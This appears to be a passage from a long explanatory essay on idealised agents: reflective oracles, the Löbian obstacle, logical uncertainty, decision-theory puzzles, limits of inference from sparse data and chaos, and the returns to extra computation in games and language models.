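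No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of answers that get arbitrarily close to that oracle's, although nobody can tell how close they are at any point. At stage k, the program has provisional answers to the first k questions, each a probability of saying yes rounded to a multiple of 2^−k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps, checks whether the answers are consistent with the results, and backtracks if no consistent set extends the answers it has. By stage 10, there are already about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, so the method is not practical.

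### A grain of truth

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game can learn to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. Each player updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises its expected reward. The main condition is that each player's starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some probability to what the others actually do.

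This condition is hard to meet because the best response to a player's beliefs may be a strategy that no player considered possible. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then to defect forever. The best response to these beliefs is another strategy of the same kind, so the beliefs contain a grain of truth. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy that neither of them considered.

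AIXI has the same problem, since its hypotheses cover only computable environments and another AIXI isn't computable.

Reflective oracles make a much larger list possible, one that includes every strategy a program can carry out using one fixed reflective oracle. All computable strategies are on this list, and so are the best responses of players whose beliefs cover the whole list. In matching pennies, a player can ask the oracle which choice has the higher expected reward. If the expected rewards are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the player's behaviour random too.

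Players with a grain of truth may still play badly if they don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player wins when the two choices match and repeats heads, heads, tails forever. The other wins when they differ but always plays heads, so it wins only a third of the rounds when it could easily do better. It started out nearly certain that any change to its routine would end all future rewards, so it never tries one and never discovers that this belief is false.

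Thompson sampling solves this by adding exploration. The player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if every player does this, the chance that any player is close to its best response approaches 1. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three 2016 co-authors, say that the earlier paper didn't fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They provide a solution and also allow more than two actions.

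| Result | Assumptions about the players | Assumptions about the game |
|---|---|---|
| Leike and colleagues: players learn to respond well in an unknown game | They share one reflective oracle and use Thompson sampling over all environments computable with it | It is computable, but it need not repeat |
| Wyeth and colleagues: reward-maximising players approach a Nash equilibrium | They share one reflective oracle and give some probability to every strategy computable with it | It repeats forever, and everyone knows their own payoffs and sees every move |

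Both results hold only in the long run, and the strategies they use are only limit-computable, so no real machine could follow them exactly. The shared oracle is the least realistic assumption. When two choices are equally good, the oracle determines how everyone breaks the tie, which keeps the players' beliefs about one another consistent. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate players, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

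Exact ties between payoffs also matter. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that adding a tiny random amount to each payoff in a game like matching pennies means the players will almost certainly never learn to predict each other. With unequal payoffs, a rational player no longer has a reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory covers only a list of games that programs can describe, which excludes arbitrary random amounts. That removes the contradiction, but real payoffs are rarely exactly equal.

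Sharing an oracle makes more sense for an agent that predicts itself. Wyeth and colleagues apply their method to Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions from its past behaviour instead of planning them, and chooses the current action that looks best given those predictions. Such an agent needs beliefs that allow for its own strategy, and a reflective oracle provides them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar result and presents a variant of the oracle called a reflective universal inductor.

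### Predicting a stronger player

A weaker reasoner can't expect to predict a stronger one move by move. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If its programmers could have worked out all its moves in their heads, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they had good reason to think it would play well, because they understood how it searched for winning positions.

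*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, uses the term for being less sure of a program's exact actions but more sure of their outcome. It is named after the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge. Suppose you can guess a strong program's next move 60 per cent of the time. If your guesses are independent, your chance of getting 40 moves in a row right is about one in 750 million, but you could still be 99 per cent sure that the program will beat an amateur.

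This confidence depends on knowing the program's goal. If its goal were to lose, greater skill would make losing more likely. The confidence also depends on the outcome being within the program's control, since no amount of skill lets a program reliably win matching pennies against a fair coin.

The same uncertainty arises whenever an agent builds a more capable successor or rewrites its own code. If it had to foresee every action of the new version, the new version couldn't be much better than the old one. *Vingean reflection* points out that even deciding to think for another minute requires an agent to trust thoughts it can't know in advance. A chess player wouldn't bother to think if it expected its next thoughts to be aimed at losing. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, ask how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself.

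### The Löbian obstacle

Consider a cautious agent that acts only when it has a proof, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't list the successor's actions, but it can prove that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that these actions will be safe, it also needs the premise that any action T proves safe is actually safe.

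Martin Löb proved in 1955 that T can't supply this step in general. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P. Christiano and colleagues put this as a proof system being able to trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. If T proved this implication for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

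1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Add "P is false" to T as an extra axiom.
2. The enlarged system can now prove that T doesn't prove P.
3. If T doesn't prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. "P is false" must therefore contradict T, which means that T proves P.

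The agent could approve the successor if it had already proved each of the successor's actions safe, but then it wouldn't need a successor to find the proofs. This is the Löbian obstacle. A strong formal system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, as set theory can for the usual axioms of arithmetic. But if each agent can trust only a successor that uses a weaker system, the agents' reasoning gets weaker with each generation instead of improving.

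*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a case where self-trust looks harmless. For any particular number, a consistent system can prove that the number doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1. The system can also prove that it could do this for every number, because if some number encoded such a proof, the system would be inconsistent and could prove anything. But it can't prove the general statement that no number encodes such a proof, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. A programmer could let a machine treat a proof that every case is provable as a proof of the general statement. The machine would then be using a stronger system, which would have the same limitation.

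The obstacle also arises outside systems for mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form certain sentences about their own beliefs, and proposes two replacements. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar question about heuristic estimators. If someone proves that there is a good argument for a higher estimate, should the estimate rise before anyone produces the argument? They think nobody can usefully answer this without a clearer idea of how such an estimator would work.

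An agent that trusts its future self without good reason can also put off a task forever. Suppose it has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. It waits because it assumes that tomorrow's version will press it. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox. They report that the known ways of avoiding both problems work only for limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an acceptable result rather than the best one.

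### How far logical inductors trust themselves

A logical inductor avoids part of the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs. Its probabilities act as prices at which betting strategies, called traders, can buy and sell bets on sentences. Some of these bets are about the prices themselves, so traders can profit when the inductor is wrong about itself.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns what it believes. Suppose a fast program names a claim and a range of probabilities each day. If the inductor's probability for the claim is clearly inside or clearly outside the range, the inductor becomes almost certain which is the case. The margin that counts as "clearly" can shrink towards zero over time.

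Near the edge of the range, the inductor has to stay uncertain. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80 per cent on a given day. At a price of 70 cents, the sentence would be true and traders could profit by buying it, while at 90 cents it would be false and they could profit by selling it. The price of such sentences therefore approaches 80 cents, and the inductor can't reliably tell whether its own price is above or below 80. This uncertainty prevents a contradiction in much the same way as the random answers of a reflective oracle.

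The self-trust theorem describes how the inductor treats its own later beliefs. Suppose it gives a claim a probability of 50 per cent today. In the cases where it will later give the claim more than 90 per cent, it already gives the claim at least about 90 per cent, even if it doesn't know what calculation would change its mind. This is a weaker version of the step that T couldn't supply, because the inductor concludes only that its later beliefs are about as reliable as their probabilities suggest, not that they must be true.

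These theorems hold only in the limit, and they cover only the inductor's own later probabilities, not those of a successor that runs a different program. They also do not show that a successor will keep the same goals or use its accurate beliefs well.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can reason about its own code may reason badly about its options. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

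With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Suppose P is provable. The agent will then find a proof and take the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P.

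More computation makes this agent do worse, because it takes the $10 by default if it stops searching early, but finds the proof and loses $5 if it searches for long enough. It never finds out that anything went wrong, because P is true.

Once the agent's code determines that it will take the $5, taking the $10 is logically impossible, and anything follows logically from an impossibility. Probability doesn't help, because calculating the expected reward from an action with probability zero requires dividing zero by zero.

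One repair is to keep the agent from ever being certain of its action. But the rare cases in which it would act differently may be unrepresentative. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then associates turning right with being broken, so it keeps turning left.

Another repair is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random. If it can't predict when it will do this, it learns what usually follows each action. However, taking an action occasionally at random can have different results from taking it as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard to an interviewer who can read their source code. The interviewer might still hire them if they would steal only rarely and at random, but would reject them if they had a policy of stealing.

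The puzzle shows that we lack a good theory of what "if I did otherwise" means for an agent that knows its own code. Demski and Garrabrant aren't worried that intelligent machines will take the $5. People choose the $10 without difficulty, and so does a designer who compares programs from the outside, as bounded optimality requires.

### When it hurts to know

Other agents can exploit the same confusion. Suppose a predictor that makes only accurate predictions tells you, "You will take the $5." If you tend to do whatever an accurate predictor announces, this prediction would come true, but so would the prediction that you will take the $10, so the predictor can control your choice by deciding which one to announce. If you would take the $10 whatever you heard, the predictor could never truthfully announce that you will take the $5.

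Learning an ordinary fact can cause similar problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a High or Low card with equal probability and can choose to show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is good at predicting how Alice thinks, and his payoff rewards him for stating his real belief.

If Alice has a Low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she has a High card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always answers one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

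Before the draw, Alice would therefore want to commit to hiding every card, but after drawing a Low card, she would rather show it. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the policy she would have chosen before she saw the card.

Now suppose the card is High if a distant digit of pi is odd and Low if it is even. Alice can calculate the digit, but Bob can't. If she calculates first and then does whatever looks best, she will show the card when the digit is even. Over many games with different digits, she again loses 50 cents on average, twice as much as if she had decided to hide the card before calculating. A free calculation could never harm the shipping firm on average when it was choosing how to load its cargo, but it can harm Alice because Bob's answer depends on how she would react to the result.

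To avoid this loss, Alice would have to update less on logical facts. She would choose a rule for what to do after each possible result, using the probabilities she had before calculating, and follow it whatever the result. If the digit turned out to be even, she would still have to give weight to the case where it was odd, although she would know that case was logically impossible.

Nobody has a satisfactory general theory of how to do this, and Demski and Garrabrant list it as an open problem. Alice needs some logical facts to choose a rule, such as the arithmetic showing that a loss of 25 cents is better than an average loss of 50 cents, but it isn't clear which facts she should use and which she should set aside. A real agent also thinks of new possibilities later, and its earlier self can't have made rules for those.

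The number of possible rules is another obstacle. With ten yes-or-no facts still to calculate and two available actions, there are 2^1,024 rules, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. The agent would have to choose among them at the start, when it had done the least thinking.

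## How much can be inferred from little data

An agent can settle a digit of pi with more computing, but it needs data to learn how a coin landed in a locked room. People disagree about how little data a superintelligence would need, and the boldest claim is that a few frames of video could suggest Einstein's theory of gravity.

### Three frames of a falling apple

The claim comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with commentary by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence. In the story, stars brighten or dim, one per second, and together encode a grid of about 4.2 million bits. The people of Earth, who are cleverer than us on average, spend ten years analysing it. Two theories survive. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed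 rules. The first 128 bits of a second grid rule out the automaton theory. By the fifth grid, people can predict almost everything they see.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near to using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity under consideration by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. It might even guess the theory from one frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. The argument has five premises:

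1. The laws of physics are simple enough to write down briefly.
2. Each new bit of data can be expected to remove up to half of the remaining probability, and a video frame has millions of bits.
3. A reasoner can invent the necessary mathematics without data, as Bernhard Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein needed them.
4. People extract far less from their data than this limit allows.
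5. A superintelligence would get much closer to the limit.

The second premise is correct. Suppose that hypotheses with 70 per cent of the probability predict that the next bit is a 1, and the rest predict a 0. The bit has a 70 per cent chance of removing 30 per cent of the probability and a 30 per cent chance of removing 70 per cent, so it removes 42 per cent on average. An even split gives the highest average, 50 per cent. Twenty bits that each split the remaining possibilities evenly would reduce a million hypotheses to one.

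Yudkowsky supports the fourth premise with the discovery of general relativity. In *Einstein’s Speed* (2008), he writes that Einstein had almost no data that called for a new theory of gravity, apart from the drift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein started from the idea that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room is accelerating or the rest of the universe is accelerating the other way. He spent several years learning the mathematics of curved spacetime, wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted, and found that Mercury's drift followed from it. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the known laws of physics have a common character, and Einstein had learned enough of it to guess the next law.

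In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's drift from an earlier version of general relativity. They got 18 arcseconds a century, when the unexplained drift was about 43. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Einstein later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. He had also inherited the laws of electricity and magnetism and the measurements behind them. His success is good evidence that people can get more out of the data they already have, but weak evidence about how much an agent could infer from seeing only an apple. Yudkowsky himself warns that we remember the people whose armchair reasoning worked, and he advises anyone who can get more evidence to get it.

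### Too many theories fit

In a reply titled *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal accepts that the laws of physics are short and that the first few images carry a great deal of information. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its middle shift more than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame could show that the apple is speeding up. But the returns diminish quickly, and the 21st frame adds little to the first 20. More pixels don't guarantee more information either, since a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost none.

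The bigger problem is that too many theories fit the frames. The apple would fall the same way if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, if the ground pulled on everything with a constant force, or if objects simply sped up until something stopped them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple.

Two apples falling side by side even look like evidence against Newton, because they don't visibly move towards each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their mutual attraction would move each by about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than that attraction does. (titotal's figure for the distance is about a tenth of this because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the point.)

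General relativity is even harder to detect. Its predictions for a slowly falling object at the Earth's surface differ from those of Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion. The evidence that persuaded physicists came from Mercury's orbit and from starlight, which bends by 1.75 arcseconds when it passes close to the Sun. titotal also reveals that the pictures of an apple and some grass in the post are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity, so no amount of intelligence could find general relativity in them.

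A defender can answer some of these objections. Yudkowsky wrote that the theory would be under consideration, while titotal takes him to mean that it would have a fairly high probability. An inverse-square law is also a natural guess in three dimensions, since an influence that spreads out evenly covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. The spaceship is a rival explanation, but a reasoner that noticed the ambiguity would already have one of Einstein's main ideas, since he began from the fact that gravity and acceleration feel the same in a closed room.

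These answers make it plausible that a superintelligence would think of general relativity early, but they don't give it a reason to believe the theory. In Yudkowsky's own story, the whole planet spent ten years thinking and still needed new data to choose between two theories.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every program from the start, so an ideal reasoner using it is already considering general relativity before it sees the first frame. The important question is how quickly it learns. Genewein and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction as the most data-efficient predictor possible, on average over all computable environments, and Solomonoff published a precise guarantee of its learning speed in 1978.

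At each step, take the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the next bit being a 1, subtract the true probability, and square the difference. The expected total of these squared errors, over a sequence of any length, is at most

(ln 2)/2 × K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a 1,000-bit law, the total is at most about 347. Giving a 50 per cent chance to a bit that is certain to be a 1 produces a squared error of 0.25, so the whole allowance equals about 1,400 such guesses. A single frame from a basic webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels, has about 7.4 million bits.

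The limit is easiest to see when the data involve no chance. Whenever the reasoner gives the correct bit less than half the probability, more than half of the remaining weight is on programs that predicted the wrong bit, and the reasoner discards them. The true program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and is never discarded, so the total weight can halve at most 1,000 times, and the reasoner can make at most 1,000 wrong guesses.

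The guarantee applies only to the ideal predictor, which no machine can run exactly, and only if the data come from a process whose probabilities a program can compute. The length K depends on the programming language, although changing the language changes K by at most the length of a translator. K also covers everything needed to predict the pixels, including the apple, the lighting and the camera. If the law takes 1,000 bits and the scene takes a million, the limit rises to about 347,000.

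The most important restriction is that the theorem is about predicting the data, not finding the right law. Suppose a program that makes things fall with a constant acceleration is 100 bits shorter than one that uses general relativity. Both predict the same pixels, so the shorter program remains 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times more probable, however many apples fall. The reasoner could predict every frame correctly and be almost certain of the wrong law. It would change its mind only after seeing something the two programs predict differently, such as Mercury's orbit. titotal is therefore right about what can be learned from falling apples, although Yudkowsky is right that people are far from the theoretical limit.

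Some critics reject the preference for short programs altogether. The economists Dominitz and Manski write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Solomonoff's theorem is a partial answer, because it doesn't assume that the world is simple. It holds for every computable process, though its limit on errors is higher for complicated ones. But the objection applies fully when the data can't separate two theories, because their ranking then depends entirely on the preference for simplicity.

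### The price in computing

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method that shows how much computation it takes to look for short programs blindly. It works on any problem where a machine can check an answer, such as finding a program that reproduces given data. In round k, the machine runs every program of up to k bits, and a program of L bits gets 2^(k−L) steps. Each extra bit in a program therefore halves its running time in that round. If a program of L bits needs t steps to produce the answer, the search finds it after roughly 2^L × t steps.

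| Length of the shortest true program | Limit on Solomonoff induction's total squared error | Factor by which Levin search multiplies the running time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 3.5 | 1,024 |
| 50 bits | 17 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 bits | 35 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 bits | 347 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

The data needed to identify a law grows in proportion to the law's length, but the computing needed to find it by search doubles with every bit. If the right program takes a million steps to run, a one-gigawatt data centre could reach programs of only about 75 bits, or nine characters of text, in a year of searching. A 1,000-bit law would be far out of reach even with 10¹²⁰ operations, Lloyd's upper limit for the observable universe.

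Physicists arrived at general relativity by building up theories in parts and testing many of the parts separately, rather than by searching for the whole law at once. Suppose a 1,000-bit law can be divided into twenty parts of 50 bits, and there are data to confirm each part before the search for the next begins. The search then needs about 20 × 2⁵⁰ attempts, which the same data centre would finish in about 23 seconds. Real laws may not divide so neatly, but the example shows how data can reduce the computation needed. An agent with only three frames has no data to confirm the early parts, so it has to find much more of the law at once.

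A superintelligence that people built wouldn't have to start from three frames either, since it could read every physics textbook. titotal concedes that a real system would be far less constrained than the one in the thought experiment, and expects that an AI with the results of all the experiments people have done could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did.

### When the data are missing

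Sometimes an agent has plenty of data and unlimited computing power but still lacks the observations that would answer its question. Economists call this an identification problem, and a larger sample doesn't solve it.

Dominitz and Manski give the example of a US election poll from May 2024. Donald Trump had the support of 54.4 per cent of the people who responded, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of those approached did so. Support in the whole population is

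(support among respondents × share who responded) + (support among the others × share who didn't)

The poll contains no information about support among people who didn't answer, which could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. On its own, it therefore shows only that Trump's support was between 0.7 and 99.4 per cent. The interval is as wide as the share of missing answers, so making a thousand times as many calls with the same response rate would not narrow it.

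Pollsters get a single figure by assuming that people who don't respond are like those who do, at least within groups defined by traits such as age or region. A weaker assumption might be that support among respondents and non-respondents differs by at most five percentage points, which would put Trump's support between about 49.5 and 59.3 per cent. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

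The same problem arises in medicine, where no survey can fix it because nobody can observe how a patient who took drug A would have done on drug B. If half the patients took each drug, and nothing is known about how they chose, the share who would recover if everyone took A can only be narrowed to an interval 50 percentage points wide.

Dominitz and Manski predict that AI of the present kind won't do better than people at finding credible assumptions to fill such gaps. Arithmetic fixes the width of the interval for every reasoner, but it doesn't establish this prediction. Their main evidence is that published machine-learning methods usually assume that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. That is a fair criticism of current practice but weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. A system that had studied thousands of earlier polls and the elections that followed might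 judge the likely difference between the two groups better than any pollster. Dominitz and Manski allow two remedies, extra data and assumptions, and such a system would be using the first. They also accept that a future AI might find an approach to uncertainty that no person can currently imagine.

### Chaos and the weather

In a chaotic system, prediction fails even if an agent knows the exact law and has measured everything, because no measurement is perfectly precise. Small errors grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, the number e. If the first measurement has an error of ε and the agent can tolerate an error of δ, its predictions are useful for about

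Lyapunov time × ln(δ/ε)

Ganguly gives a version of this formula with an added constant. Suppose the Lyapunov time is one day, the thermometers are accurate to a thousandth of a degree, and a forecast is useful while its error is below one degree. The forecast then stays useful for about 6.9 days. Each millionfold improvement in the thermometers' accuracy would add 13.8 days. Predicting a position to within a metre after 100 Lyapunov times would require an initial error more than 10²⁸ times smaller than a proton.

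The formula applies to the exact course of events. Averages can remain predictable for much longer, which is why anyone can forecast that London will be warmer next July than next January.

Weather may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems. If so, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. For example, if the first halving of the error adds a day, the next half a day and the next a quarter, no number of halvings can add more than two days in total. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated from detailed simulations that the limit for useful forecasts of daily weather outside the tropics is about 10 days with current methods, and that reducing the initial errors tenfold would extend it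 by up to five days.

Weather models trained on decades of past data now rival conventional ones and need far less computing to run. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to test the supposed two-week limit on forecasting. They adjusted the starting conditions of each forecast to match the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

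Vonich and Hakim needed the later weather to find the right adjustments, so a forecaster couldn't use their method. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different learned model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that a learned model failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors, which makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit is an estimate and could be too low, but these experiments are weak evidence that a superintelligence could forecast daily weather a month ahead.

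### Choosing better experiments

An agent that can act can choose which data to collect. Finding the true hypothesis among 1,000 equally likely ones could take 999 tests if each test rules out only one, but ten tests are enough if each rules out half of those that remain.

Experiments can overcome most of the difficulties with the apple. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls by hanging two small ones from a wire, placing balls of about 160 kilograms near them, and shutting out draughts. titotal cites this to show that discovery requires special equipment, since nobody would perform such an experiment by accident. But it also shows that one careful person in the eighteenth century could measure a force far too weak for a webcam to detect. A superintelligence with a laboratory and a telescope would be in a much better position than one with a webcam.

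Experiments also help with missing data. If doctors assign patients to drugs at random, the results of those who took drug A are a fair guide to how the others would have done on it. This solves the problem for averages, but only if everyone follows the plan. If 10 per cent of the patients on drug A drop out and nothing is known about them, the share who recovered on it is again uncertain by 10 percentage points. No experiment can show how one patient would have done on both drugs at the same moment.

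Other questions don't allow repeated experiments. Dominitz and Manski note that there is only one climate history to learn from, so several climate models fit it reasonably well. For chaotic systems, more precise measurements extend how far ahead we can predict only logarithmically.

### Controlling what one can't predict

An agent may not need to predict a system if it can keep correcting it. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a palm will lean a minute from now, but a person can keep it upright by moving their hand. If the broom's Lyapunov time is one second and the person corrects it ten times a second, an error grows by only about 11 per cent between corrections. The broom can stay up for an hour, or 3,600 Lyapunov times, which no one could achieve with a single push at the start.

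According to control theory, stabilizing a simple system that is unstable in only one direction takes a minimum of just over 1.44 bits of measurement per Lyapunov time, or about 144 bits over 100 Lyapunov times. Predicting the system over the same period also takes about 144 extra bits of precision, but they must all be in the first measurement, while a controller can collect them along the way.

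Chaos can even reduce the energy needed for control, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA sent an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet on very little fuel by making small course changes where the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun made its path most sensitive.

To control an unstable system, an agent must measure and respond faster than errors grow, and have enough force to correct them. A person can do this when balancing a broom. Controlling the atmosphere would take sensors and machinery across much of the planet. To divert a storm with one small push weeks earlier, an agent would have to predict what the push would do, so it would face the same limit as a forecaster. Opponents can also resist the agent's actions, or choose their own at random.

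Controlling the consequences of an event is often easier than predicting it. A farmer with a barn can keep a harvest dry without knowing when it will rain, and a city with good flood defences depends less on the forecast. This works when someone knows which outcomes to guard against and can afford the protection. It doesn't help with questions about the past, such as whether a patient who died on drug A would have lived on drug B.

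## What faster and longer thinking buys

When a problem needs no new observations, an agent can get further just by computing more. It can take each step faster, run more copies in parallel, or use a better algorithm. A puzzle that the cryptographer Ron Rivest published in 1999 shows how different these are. The task is to start with 2 and square repeatedly, about 80 trillion times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a certain 616-digit number each time.

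Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so as far as anyone knows, a million computers would finish no sooner than one. Rivest expected the puzzle to last about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for three and a half years, while a team with a specially configured chip needed about two months. Anyone who knew the two prime factors of the 616-digit number could solve the puzzle in a fraction of a second, because a shortcut reduces the work to about two thousand squarings.

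### Dividing the work between copies

Most jobs are less extreme than Rivest's puzzle, since some of the work can go to separate machines. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how much the rest matters. If a share s of a job must run one step after another, and N copies divide the remainder perfectly, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

| Serial share of the work | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | Limit |
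|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 | 5 |

If 5 per cent of a year-long project is serial, the project takes at least 18 days however many copies of the AI work on it. Running each copy ten times faster would cut those 18 days to less than two if the serial part consists of thinking. If it consists of waiting for cells to grow, neither faster thinking nor more copies will shorten it.

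Copies can also do more work in the same time instead of finishing sooner. A group of 10,000 can explore 10,000 approaches to a problem in the time one agent needs to explore one. Trying encryption keys, testing designs, searching the literature and checking the separate steps of a finished proof are all easy to split among copies. A long deduction in which each step depends on the last is hard to split, as is a plan in which every decision changes the options for the next.

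People have trouble pooling their thinking too. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. They had a day for each move and advice from several strong young players. They gave him a difficult game, but he won.

### What extra computing bought in games

Board games allow unusually precise measurements of how much extra computing improves play, because programs can play one another thousands of times. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other. Looking one half-move further ahead added roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at greater depths. If each extra half-move multiplied the work by five or six, doubling the computing added about 80 points, enough to score 61 per cent against the original.

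DeepMind's 2017 Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055 when it did no search and simply played the move its neural network ranked highest. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. With a gap that large, the version without search would almost never beat the version with it.

Andy Jones studied the pattern more systematically in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained programs on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Until play was nearly perfect, a program with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two games in three. Jones also found that training and search could replace each other. A program with ten times more training reached the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search.

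How large these returns look depends on the measure. If the odds of winning double with each doubling of computing, a program with a thousand times its rival's computing will win about 999 games in 1,000. But Jones found that each extra row and column on the board multiplied the computing needed for near-perfect play by about seven. A thousand times more computing would extend near-perfect play to a board only three or four rows and columns larger.

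### Longer reasoning in language models

A language model can use extra computing power by writing more reasoning before it answers, or by making many attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training on problems with checkable answers had taught its model R1-Zero to write much longer chains of reasoning. During this training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 86.7 per cent.

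The first gain mixes better training with longer reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues separated the two in *s1* (2025) by changing only how long a trained model reasoned. Whenever the model was about to finish, they inserted "Wait" to make it continue. Its score on the same competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent and then levelled off. The test has 30 questions, so the extra reasoning added about two correct answers.

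Longer reasoning can make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues asked models how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, and added an irrelevant remark about a 61 per cent probability that the fruits were particular varieties. Claude models did worse on such questions when they reasoned for longer, because the irrelevant details increasingly distracted them. An agent therefore also has to judge when to stop thinking.

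Repeated attempts work best when a program can recognise a correct answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) reports that a model fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250, when automatic tests picked out the successful repairs. If every attempt at every fault had an independent 15.9 per cent chance of success, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, but repetition did little for the many faults that were beyond the model. On tasks without an automatic check, the usual ways of choosing among answers stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

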